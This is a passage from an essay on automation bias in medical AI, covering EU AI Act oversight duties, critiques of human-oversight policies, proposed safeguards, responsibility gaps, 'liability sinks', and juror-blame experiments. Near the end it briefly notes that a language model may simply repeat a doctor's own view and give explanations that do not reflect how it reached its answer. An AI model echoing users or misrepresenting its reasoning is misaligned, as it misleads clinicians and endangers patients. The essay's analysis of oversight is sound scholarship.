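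Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that moving some skills from people to machines is not harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. If the AI helps, practice on real patients deprives those patients of its benefit. Simulated cases would avoid that but take up staff time.

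### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations and to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output (as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other psychological bias and does not mention the opposite tendency to reject good advice.

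Article 14 places its duty on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article places these duties on an employed doctor who reviews the AI's advice, but a doctor who uses AI in her own practice may count as a deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. Developers control the display and the instructions, while hospitals control workload, staffing and training. They therefore think it plausible to read Article 26 as also requiring hospitals to make overseers aware of the bias.

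Making clinicians aware of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did worse when the AI was wrong, despite their training. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that developers will treat the duty to raise awareness as a requirement to print a warning, and argue that the law should demand measures that make automation bias less likely.

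Even that could backfire if the measures make doctors more suspicious of all advice. Suppose a warning raises the share of errors that the reviewer catches from 60% to 70%, but also her rate of wrong rejections from 3% to 5%. Total errors would rise from 48.5 to 62.5. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that developers may have an incentive to encourage this overcorrection, since the Act singles out over-reliance. They also suggest that lawmakers may have deliberately chosen to tolerate some human error to keep people in charge.

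Enforcement will be hard because a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions overseers received or check time stamps for signs of inattention. A record of a doctor approving 40 scans in two minutes would be much stronger evidence than one missed clot.

These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed them in July 2026 by adopting an amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Freshfields. Most medical AI will count as high-risk, according to Taylor Wessing, because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it. Industry groups lobbied for a separate route under device law alone.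 They did not get it, but they may still succeed because a pending revision of the device rules would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

### Whether required oversight makes bad systems acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by a computer, some required that people be free to override its advice, and some demanded "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies ask. London police, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. US judges did override risk-scoring software, but often to detain defendants it had recommended releasing.

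Green argues that requiring human oversight makes matters worse if the oversight does not work. Officials who would have refused to adopt a flawed system may accept it because a person will check the results. When the system then causes harm, blame shifts away from the leaders who chose it and the company that sold it, and onto the front-line worker who approved the output, who in a hospital would be the night-shift doctor.

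In discussing a Wisconsin court case, Green raises a dilemma that also applies to medicine. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may only support decisions people would have made anyway. Likewise, an AI system can improve a doctor's decisions only if she sometimes follows it when she would have decided otherwise. A rule requiring her to benefit from the AI without depending on it gives her no guidance for cases where she disagrees with it.

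The evidence may be more mixed than Green suggests. Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism, but they cite cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and research on what helps operators do so. Green also cites an exception, a US child-protection agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

Another reply is that medicine differs from courts and policing. A doctor can often order another test and may learn within days who was right, whereas a judge who detains a defendant never finds out what that person would have done if released. Researchers can also test doctors and AI together, as they did in the Swedish breast-screening trial. But a trial of one product in one country does not show that oversight works for a different product in an emergency department at night.

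Green's advice to improve or abandon an algorithm that needs many overrides is also too strict in some cases. In the table above, the reviewer who wrongly rejects only 1% of correct suggestions reduces total errors from 50 to 29.5. If doctors would make 100 errors without the AI, abandoning it because it needs correction would hurt patients.

However, that argument depends on knowing the reviewer's figures, and Green mainly proposes that institutions be required to produce such evidence. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. Hospitals may not need a public vote on every purchase, but the replies do not refute the demand for evidence. A hospital that cites its doctors' review as a reason to trust a system should be able to show that the review reduces errors.

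### Safeguards and their tests

The most common proposal is for clinicians to record their own reading before they see the AI's. Health Education England describes a version in which the clinician enters an opinion, sees the AI's result, and then records whether she has changed her mind. This makes any conflict visible and leaves a record that investigators can use after an error and that may influence how jurors see the clinician. The suggestion came from interviews rather than a trial.

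Experiments partly support having clinicians form their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. But deferring less does not always reduce errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who gave their own opinion first did no better than those who saw the AI's first. Health Education England also warns that clinicians may be more likely to reject good advice when it comes late.

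The extra time depends on what the doctor would otherwise have done. If she would have read the whole scan anyway, she only has to enter her opinion. At 30 seconds a scan, that would take half an hour a day for a radiologist who reads 60 scans. If the hospital bought the AI so that she could read less, a full first reading would cancel much of the time saved. Health Education England asks for the recording to be as automatic as possible, but does not measure how long it takes.

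Prompts that force reflection are meant to interrupt automatic acceptance, for example by asking the doctor to name one finding that counts against the AI's diagnosis before she can accept it. A simple reminder to check is probably not enough, since telling Skitka's students to verify every instruction made no reliable difference to their errors. Prompts also take time in every case, including the large majority in which the AI is right. If each prompt took 20 seconds to answer, prompts would add about five and a half hours over 1,000 cases, and doctors might soon learn to type anything just to dismiss them.

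Showing doctors how uncertain the AI is could help them direct their effort to the cases that need it. The best test so far is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) posted in June. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also received a nudge, a change to the display meant to steer behaviour without removing any choice.

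The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests to remind them that it makes mistakes. It also gave each recommendation a numerical rating and a traffic light, based on the average confidence of three language models. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

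This is encouraging, but the interval runs from a trivial benefit to a large one. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so it cannot show which of them helped. Besides encouraging physicians to think, the traffic light gave them a second automated opinion on whether the recommendation was right. That opinion may be better at exposing planted errors than natural ones, since different language models may make the same mistakes. A green light on a wrong recommendation could even do harm by persuading physicians to give up a right answer, as the CORA physicians did most readily when a cited passage seemed to support the wrong one.

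Under the plan, both groups had a single session of about 75 minutes, so the benefit did not require a longer one. The nudge may still have led physicians to spend more time on some cases and less on others. On a ward, a red light would save time only if it allowed doctors to spend less time on the other cases.

Routing takes this idea further by sending only some cases to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the AI proposes a set of possible answers instead of one. The developer chooses the minimum probability, such as 95%, that the set contains the right answer. The system decides alone when the set has one answer, and a person chooses when it has several. On certain tasks, limiting people to the proposed set made the joint decisions more accurate. But the guarantee is an average over many cases, and it may fail for patients who differ from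 those the developer used to calibrate the method.

A reviewer who adds more errors than she removes can become useful if she sees only the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 4% of right suggestions. If the system sends her only the 200 least certain cases, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors, she misses 16 errors and adds 6.4 by rejecting right suggestions. The other ten errors, in cases where the AI was more confident, reach patients without review. The total is about 32 errors, compared with 58 when she reviewed everything, and she reads a fifth as many cases. These figures are also invented, and probably optimistic, because cases that are difficult for the AI are likely to be harder for her as well.

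Auditing acceptance rates takes clinicians almost no time, because the software can count how often they agree with it. Green reports that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. But the rate alone is a poor measure of how well someone reviews. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of those errors and wrongly rejects 3% of the right suggestions accepts about 94% of all suggestions and leaves 48.5 errors per 1,000. Another reviewer could reach the same rate by rejecting suggestions at random, and would leave about 103. A perfect reviewer would accept 95%, so a hospital that pressed its doctors to disagree more often could easily increase errors.

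A useful audit therefore needs many cases, and skilled staff with time to establish which of the AI's suggestions were right. If the AI made 50 errors in 1,000 confirmed cases and clinicians caught 60% of them, that catch rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. A hospital could get an answer sooner by mixing scans that the AI is known to have misread into practice sessions, as long as no real patient's treatment depended on them.

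## Who is morally responsible for a harmful AI-assisted decision

Suppose the night-shift doctor accepts the software's all-clear, but the scan did show a clot, and the patient dies before the radiologist arrives at eight. People who ask who was responsible may be asking any of four questions. The first is what caused the death. The software's error, the doctor's decision to wait and the lack of a radiologist at night all did, since the patient might well have lived if any of them had been different. The second is who is answerable, meaning who owes the family an account of what happened and why. The third is who is blameworthy, meaning who deserves criticism or resentment. The fourth is who should pay compensation.

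A person or institution can cause a harm, answer for it or compensate for it without being to blame. A pharmacist who hands out pills that the factory mislabelled helps cause a poisoning but is not to blame for it. A new hospital director has to answer for a death that happened before she started. A government may compensate people who had a rare reaction to a vaccine even though nobody did anything wrong.

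Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for a harm only if she had control over what happened and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. A doctor who prescribes penicillin without reading the allergy on the chart does not know that it will harm the patient, but she is to blame because reading the chart was easy and was her job.

Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that users of an opaque system can decide only whether to rely on it. A doctor who cannot tell when to reject the system's advice can still make that choice, but has little control over whether the patient gets the right treatment.

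### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap exists when harm has occurred and nobody meets the conditions for blame. The best-known argument that AI creates such gaps comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. Under the traditional rule he describes, the maker is responsible if a machine does not work as specified. Otherwise the operator is responsible, because she can learn from the manual what the machine will do and so has control over it. Matthias argued that this rule fails for machines that learn, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict how such machines will behave.

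His argument can be adapted to a clinician who follows AI advice:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had control over it and knew, or should have known, that it was coming.
2. The clinician could not have known that the advice was wrong.
3. The developer neither foresaw nor controlled the software's output for this patient.
4. The AI system is not a moral agent, so it cannot be to blame.
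5. There is nobody else to blame.
6. So nobody is to blame.

The adapted argument applies to more systems than Matthias had in mind. He was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office block. He also discussed moral and legal responsibility together, whereas the argument above is only about blame. Even if the argument succeeds, somebody may still have to answer to the family or compensate them.

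### What the clinician could have known

People are often to blame for harm they did not know was coming. A driver who speeds past a school does not know that a child will step into the road, but we blame him because he took a risk without a good reason. The first premise is therefore too strict. The night-shift doctor could not have known that the software had missed a clot, but we should still ask whether accepting the clear result was a reasonable risk.

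Whether the doctor is to blame depends on what else the doctor knew. If the doctor had little reason to suspect a clot before the scan, leaving the patient untreated until morning after a clear result is easy to defend. If the suspicion was strong, the remaining risk of a clot is several times higher, so the decision is harder to defend unless the patient was also likely to bleed.

Ignorance is no excuse if it is the clinician's own fault. Suppose a hospital held a 20-minute briefing explaining that its software often misses small clots on blurred scans, and a doctor skipped it to go home early. Months later, on a night shift, she has no way of knowing that a clear result from a blurred scan is weak evidence. She is still to blame, because she could have learned this at the briefing and skipped it for a poor reason.

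The doctor can be blamed for the death because she missed the briefing only if she could have foreseen that she might need what it taught, and if missing it made a difference. Suppose she had also failed to check whether the software had processed the scan. If it had, she was careless, but that carelessness did not contribute to the death.

Automation bias is harder to classify, because a clinician usually does not notice it and cannot decide to be unbiased. But she may be able to write down her own reading before she opens the AI's result. If she can, and she knows about the bias but never does this, she is partly to blame for its effects. If the display shows the AI's result on top of the image from the start, more of the blame belongs to whoever designed or chose that display.

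### What the developer and the hospital could foresee

Matthias argues that developers of learning systems gradually lose control over them. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can correct any of them, but someone who trains a neural network cannot read what it has learned and can only test it. If the network keeps learning after the sale, even those tests go out of date. His medical example is a program used in places without an experienced pathologist to look for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its programmer accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible for those false alarms if everyone clearly knew the program's limitations beforehand.

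The developer of an embolism detector cannot foresee that it will miss a particular patient's clot, but can measure how often it misses similar clots. Matthias considers this objection and rejects it, because a statistic does not guarantee that any particular result will be right.

Matthias is correct that a foreseeable error rate does not by itself make the developer blameworthy. A surgeon whose operation saves 98 patients in 100 is not to blame for the two who die if she operated well and had told them the risk. But it also matters whether the developer had good reason to accept the error rate and whether it told the hospital. A developer that knew its software found only 60% of small clots on blurred scans, but advertised 93%, would be to blame for deaths among those patients even if it had not foreseen any particular death. Matthias allows that a lift maker might be responsible for selling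 lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this a different point, but the family of a patient who died would probably see little difference.

The argument is also weaker for software that doesn't change after the hospital installs it, because the developer can test exactly what it sells.

The fifth premise, that there is nobody else to blame, leaves out the hospital. Suppose its embolism software reports no clot in 2,000 scans a year, and one in 80 of those reports is wrong. Each report a doctor sees is very probably right, but the hospital's managers can expect about 25 missed clots a year unless someone catches them. The managers can therefore foresee the harm better than the doctor can, and they have more ways to prevent it because they control staffing, time and training.

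The managers may have a good defence. If they cannot recruit radiologists for the night shift, and doctors would miss 60 clots reading alone but 25 with the software, then installing it was the right decision even though it sometimes fails. Matthias makes a similar point about the lung cancer program, which was meant for places that had no expert to verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. This defence does not excuse the managers for neglecting cheap precautions, such as telling doctors which scans the software reads badly or paying a radiologist to take calls at home.

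### Whether an AI system can be to blame

An embolism detector is not a plausible target for blame. It does not know that a patient exists or that missing a clot is bad, and it could not have decided to be more careful. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, the philosophers Kempt and Nagel (2021) distinguish acting from behaving. We can explain a person's actions by her reasons. Kempt and Nagel think that an AI system only behaves, and that behaving, however precisely, is not enough for responsibility. Another objection to blaming the detector is that blame has no point when its target cannot suffer or learn from it.

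Language models make it harder to decide whether an AI system can itself be blamed. A model can discuss why a missed clot matters, give reasons for a recommendation, admit a mistake and answer differently after criticism. If being a moral agent only requires recognising moral reasons and adjusting one's conduct to them, such a model seems to meet at least part of the requirement. A sceptic would answer that it produces the words of an apology without caring about the patient, and that a system that does not remember the case the next day cannot take responsibility for it. Whether blame requires feelings and a lasting self, or only the right pattern of responses, remains unsettled.

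Blaming an AI system for a bad recommendation would not necessarily clear the other parties, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. When a hospital leaves a careless nurse unsupervised, blaming the nurse does not clear the hospital. Likewise, the AI system's developer could still be to blame for releasing it, and the hospital for using it. The software also has no assets to compensate the family.

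### Whether a gap remains and whether it matters

Despite the objections, nobody is to blame for a wrong AI result if the developer tested its software well and disclosed the weaknesses, the hospital trained its staff and arranged help, and the doctor weighed the result sensibly. But the argument does not show that AI errors generally leave nobody to blame.

Long before AI, patients were sometimes harmed without anyone being morally responsible. A patient may die of a rare reaction to a drug that the company tested properly and the doctor had good reason to prescribe. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. He says that nobody is responsible in such a case and that society bears the cost.

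The philosopher Peter Königs argues that people who worry about responsibility gaps must show both that the gaps arise and that they are a problem, and he thinks we need not be too concerned if they do arise. After a patient's death, a hospital could give the family a full account, compensate them and retest the software even if nobody deserved blame. This would address the concerns that the family would get no acknowledgement and that nobody would have a reason to prevent the next death. John Danaher, in work that Jotwell reviews, uses the term "accountability gap" for cases in which nobody can give a public account of the harm. A hospital can prevent that kind of gap by deciding in advance who will investigate and report.

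*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could take responsibility for AI-caused harm simply by saying so. People do seem able to make themselves answerable this way. A medical director who announces that she will answer for the hospital's AI systems takes on a duty to explain their errors, much as she would by making a promise. But her announcement does not seem able to make her blameworthy, because it does not change what she controlled or could have known.

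*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". We should separate cases in which nobody is to blame from cases in which we cannot find out who is. For example, if the hospital kept no record of which software version it was running, investigators may never learn whether the developer had already fixed the fault. Somebody may still be to blame, and better records would help to show who.

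### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

After an accident, blame may fall on the wrong person rather than on no one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system over which they had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator is blamed, which protects the technology's reputation.

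One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident much worse by shutting off pumps supplying cooling water. They believed there was too much water, because a valve had jammed open and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Managers had also ignored persistent trouble with the filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

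Elish argues that the focus on the operators' mistakes hid how designers, managers and regulators had created the conditions for them. She does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

Operators do not always absorb the blame. In the mid-1980s, a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so technicians delivered more. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and because patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign of a malfunction.

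The night-shift doctor is in a worse position than those technicians because the doctor saw the dark branch, which critics can call a warning, and the doctor's name is on the decision. The few famous accidents Elish describes show how a moral crumple zone can form, but they are not evidence of how often this happens in hospitals.

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about legal liability. A liability sink is a clinician who is held legally liable for an AI's errors because she formally made the final decision. Usually, the AI recommends a treatment and the clinician accepts it or makes her own decision. She may not know, for example, that a diabetes program is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. She is the easiest person to hold liable, even though other people designed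 the program, bought it and approved its safety.

A clinician can be a liability sink without being a moral crumple zone, or the reverse. For example, a court could hold a clinician liable even if all her colleagues think she did her best, and newspapers could blame a clinician whom nobody sues.

Lawton and colleagues also worry about what the arrangement does to clinicians. Those involved in serious errors can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and some have killed themselves. Learning from the error often helps them to cope, but that is difficult when nobody can explain why the AI made it. Many may decide that the safest course is to switch the software off. (Tom Lawton runs clinical AI at a group of English hospitals, and his declaration of interests describes him as "a potential liability sink".)

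Their paper argues that clinicians are at risk but does not count how often they have suffered the consequences of an AI error. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes a later project by some of the same researchers, in which real clinicians held simulated consultations with actors as patients. Both groups agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This is evidence of what people expect, but courts may decide otherwise.

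One proposed remedy is an insurance scheme in which clinicians and software companies share the cost of AI-related harm. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith (2024) argue that legal responsibility should be planned before healthcare adopts AI. Lawton and colleagues also suggest changing what the AI provides. A diabetes program could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, instead of recommending insulin, and the doctor and patient could then decide together. The doctor would understand that decision and could fairly be held responsible for it. This approach would help less with a scan, where the doctor mainly needs to know whether there is a clot.

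### The case for keeping the clinician responsible

There are good reasons not to excuse clinicians too easily. A doctor accepts a professional duty to her patient, and that duty does not lapse when a program produces a recommendation. Kempt and Nagel argue that a physician must still make her own diagnosis even when a machine is more accurate, because otherwise nobody could be responsible for a mistake.

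The patient also needs someone who can explain the decision. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) connects being answerable to patients with being able to reconstruct the reasons for a treatment. A developer who has never met the patient cannot reconstruct those reasons, but the clinician can at least explain what she saw, what the software reported and why she chose as she did.

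These two reasons support making the clinician answerable, but they do not show that she deserves blame whenever the AI is wrong. She may be able to give the family a full answer without admitting fault, for example by truthfully explaining that she saw something odd, had nobody to ask and judged that the software was probably right.

The remaining reason is that a doctor who expects blame for accepting a bad result has an incentive to look at the scan herself. But if she cannot read scans well enough to check the result, fear of blame may only lead her to defer to the AI to protect herself. The hospital needs incentives too. If doctors take all the blame for missed clots, managers have less reason to pay for a night radiologist, who could catch many of the 25 clots missed each year in the example above.

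### Asking a colleague and asking a machine

AI advice can look like a colleague's second opinion. Doctors have always relied on colleagues, and we seldom blame them for trusting a good one.

Kempt and Nagel accept that AI may become as accurate as a colleague but deny that it can replace one. If the night-shift doctor phones a radiologist who sees no clot on the scan, the doctor can ask whether she noticed the dark branch, why she thinks it is blur and how sure she is. The doctor can also mention the patient's racing pulse, and she may look again. She shares responsibility for her advice. The embolism software offers none of this. A doctor who disagrees with it must either accept a result they cannot confirm or reject it without being able to explain why it is wrong.

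They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", under which another physician must give an opinion if the AI contradicts the first physician's diagnosis, and nobody needs to do anything more if it agrees.

To support the rule, they imagine a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a physician's diagnosis and dies before the two can discuss it. They think the physician may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis. That seems right if there is time to ask someone else. But if the colleague's last note read "clot, lower left branch" and nobody else was available until morning, ignoring it would be reckless. An opinion without reasons is still evidence, and its weight depends on the record of whoever gave it.

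Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that a doctor's agreement with an AI needs justification too, since the two may agree for different reasons or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. They argue that if disagreement with an opaque system calls for a second physician, then so does agreement, and the AI would save no time.

In the earlier example, the doctor is right in 80% of cases and the software in 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree in 74 cases out of 100 and are both wrong in only two of those, whereas the doctor is wrong in most of the cases where they disagree. Extending the rule to agreements would require 74 more consultations to catch at most two errors. Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement does not guarantee a correct decision, but a hospital would still have good reason to treat disagreements differently.

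That conclusion would be weaker if the doctor and the software tended to misread the same blurred scans. Agreement also means little if the doctor sees the AI's answer first. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, acknowledge that a doctor might let the AI diagnose first and then fit her own diagnosis to its answer.

Pozzi and colleagues test the rule on an embolism case of their own. A 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small clot. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinner, but the doctor prefers close monitoring without treatment. Waiting for another physician could harm the patient, and that physician might recommend a third option. Pozzi and colleagues suggest treating the disagreement as information. The doctor knows that the patient looks stable and fears bleeding, while the system has compared many similar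 patients. The doctor might reasonably settle on a short course of treatment, which neither she nor the system had proposed.

This is sensible when there is a middle course. But Pozzi and colleagues also oppose any standard procedure for disagreements, which leaves a doctor at three in the morning with more discretion and less protection if the patient dies. The rule of disagreement at least requires a hospital to have somebody available to give the second opinion.

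A doctor can question a language model and present new evidence to it, as they could with a colleague. But the model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and the model may repeat the doctor's own view, as the AI often did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. An answer that only repeats the doctor's suspicions is no use as a second opinion, whether it comes from a model or a colleague.

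### Two versions of the night shift

In one version of the embolism case, the patient is stable, so the doctor has time to phone the on-call radiologist. The hospital has also told staff that the software is unreliable on blurred scans. The doctor sees the dark branch on a blurred scan, assumes the software is right, and moves on to the next patient. The first patient dies of the clot at six.

This doctor is to blame. Phoning the radiologist would have taken a few minutes, and the doctor should have known that the clear result was weak evidence. The software's good average record makes the mistake easier to understand but does not excuse it, because the hospital had warned staff about scans like this one. The hospital took reasonable precautions, and the developer is not to blame if it disclosed the software's weakness. If the doctor had phoned and the radiologist had also seen only blur,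 the patient might still have died, but the doctor would not have been to blame.

In the other version, the doctor is alone with nine patients, and no radiologist is available until eight. The software displays "no embolism", and neither the developer nor the hospital has told anyone about its trouble with blurred scans. The patient had a bleeding ulcer last week, so a blood thinner could also be fatal. The doctor follows the negative result, and the patient dies.

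This doctor could have rejected the result but had no way to find out whether doing so would save the patient or cause a fatal bleed. Nor was the doctor at fault for not knowing about the software's weakness. Blaming the doctor would create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

Whether anyone else is to blame depends on what the developer and the managers knew and could have done. The developer is to blame if it found the weakness in testing and left it out of the instructions. The managers are to blame if they refused a neighbouring hospital's offer to share its on-call radiologist at a modest price. If reasonable testing would not have revealed the weakness and the hospital could not afford help at night, nobody is to blame. The doctor would still owe the family an honest account of the dark branch and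 the decision to wait, and the managers would have to explain why there was nobody to call.

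## Whom jurors and the public blame

The people who judge a real case may not blame whoever deserves it most. To find out whom they blame, researchers write a short story about a patient harmed after an AI-assisted decision, change one detail, and compare the judgments of people who read different versions.

### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues published the main experiment of this kind in NEJM AI in 2025. They asked 652 people to judge a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 others to judge one who had missed a cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the case. In one, the radiologist had not used AI. In two, the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two, the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. One version in each of these pairs also gave the AI's error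 rate. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

| Share siding with the patient | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Compared with using no AI, the radiologist fared 17 points worse in the bleed case and 14 points worse in the cancer case after rejecting correct advice. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the radiologist fared six points better in the bleed case and two points better in the cancer case, but neither difference was statistically significant. A shared mistake may still offer some protection, because with about 130 people in each group, the bleed figures are compatible with anything from a benefit of about 18 points to a penalty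 of about six. The penalty for rejecting a correct alert is much better established. Bernstein sees "a real potential for legal repercussions" when a radiologist misses what the AI found, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

Hindsight may explain part of this asymmetry. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody points out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. In the version where the AI found the bleed, it flagged the bleed before the patient came to harm, so some extra blame is reasonable because the radiologist had more evidence than one working alone. A bleed that the AI also missed was probably hard to see, yet participants gave the radiologist little credit for that.

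Participants were less likely to side with the patient when they knew the AI's error rate. Some learned that only 1% of the scans the AI marks as clear contain a bleed. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this lowered the share siding with the patient from 50.0% to 34.0%. Others learned that half of the AI's alerts are false alarms, which lowered the share from 72.9% to 48.8% when the radiologist had rejected a correct alert. The effects were smaller in the cancer case.

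Both reactions make sense. Trusting an AI's clear result is a reasonable risk if such results are almost always right, and rejecting an alert is not obviously careless if half of them are false. The night-shift doctor could cite a similarly low error rate for clear results if a clot had seemed unlikely before the scan. But the doctor had also noticed the dark branch, which could make jurors less forgiving.

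Despite these results, radiologists may be legally safer with AI than without it, because AI can also prevent misses. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss ten bleeds, and every miss led to a trial decided by one of Bernstein's participants. She would lose 5.6 of the ten trials on average. Now suppose an AI system flags nine of the ten bleeds, and she accepts two-thirds of its correct alerts. She would miss three bleeds that the AI flagged and one that it also missed, and would lose about 2.7 trials. If she accepted only one correct alert in ten, roughly the rate at which the dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues switched to correct advice, she would lose about 6.4 trials. That is more than she would lose without AI, because most of the AI's correct alerts would have become evidence against her.

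### Reading the scan before seeing the AI

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether a radiologist's workflow changes how people judge the same mistake. They published the results in Nature Health in March 2026, after posting them under the title *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding. Doctors gave the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous when the brain is bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

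In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of the 142 people given that version (75%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and then again with it, and 74 of 140 people (53%) sided with the patient. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33.

According to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the earlier experiment used the same hypothetical case, so the figures can be compared. The 75% is close to the earlier 72.9% for rejecting a correct alert, and the 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist who had no AI. An initial reading by the radiologist therefore seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, although comparing two studies gives weaker evidence than comparing groups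 within one.

The experiment changed two things at once, because the radiologist in the second version both looked at the scan twice and formed a view before seeing the AI's result. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the early view alone might explain the effect. A third version in which the radiologist saw the AI's result during both readings would have separated the two explanations.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward the deliberate process of reading a scan twice and see a single reading as passively deferring to the AI. The point about reading twice is plausible, but deference does not fit the story, because the radiologist who read the scan once had rejected the AI's finding. Participants may instead have thought that this radiologist dismissed a warning after looking too briefly.

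The patient in the story suffered the same injury with or without the extra reading, so participants were rewarding evidence of care. A hospital that adopted double reading for legal reasons would still have to find out whether it reduced mistakes. AJMC (2026) also points out that nobody knows whether double reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality too. The night-shift doctor would be in that position if there were a clot.

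### Accepting and rejecting treatment advice

Radiologists decide whether an abnormality is present, but many other doctors use AI to choose a treatment, which can be compared with accepted practice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested a worry among legal scholars that doctors would avoid unusual AI recommendations for fear of being sued.

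Participants, who were broadly representative of US adults, read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either a standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard one of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Higher ratings meant less blame.

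| Mean reasonableness rating | Physician accepted the advice | Physician rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended standard care | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| AI recommended non-standard care | 5.09 | 4.55 |

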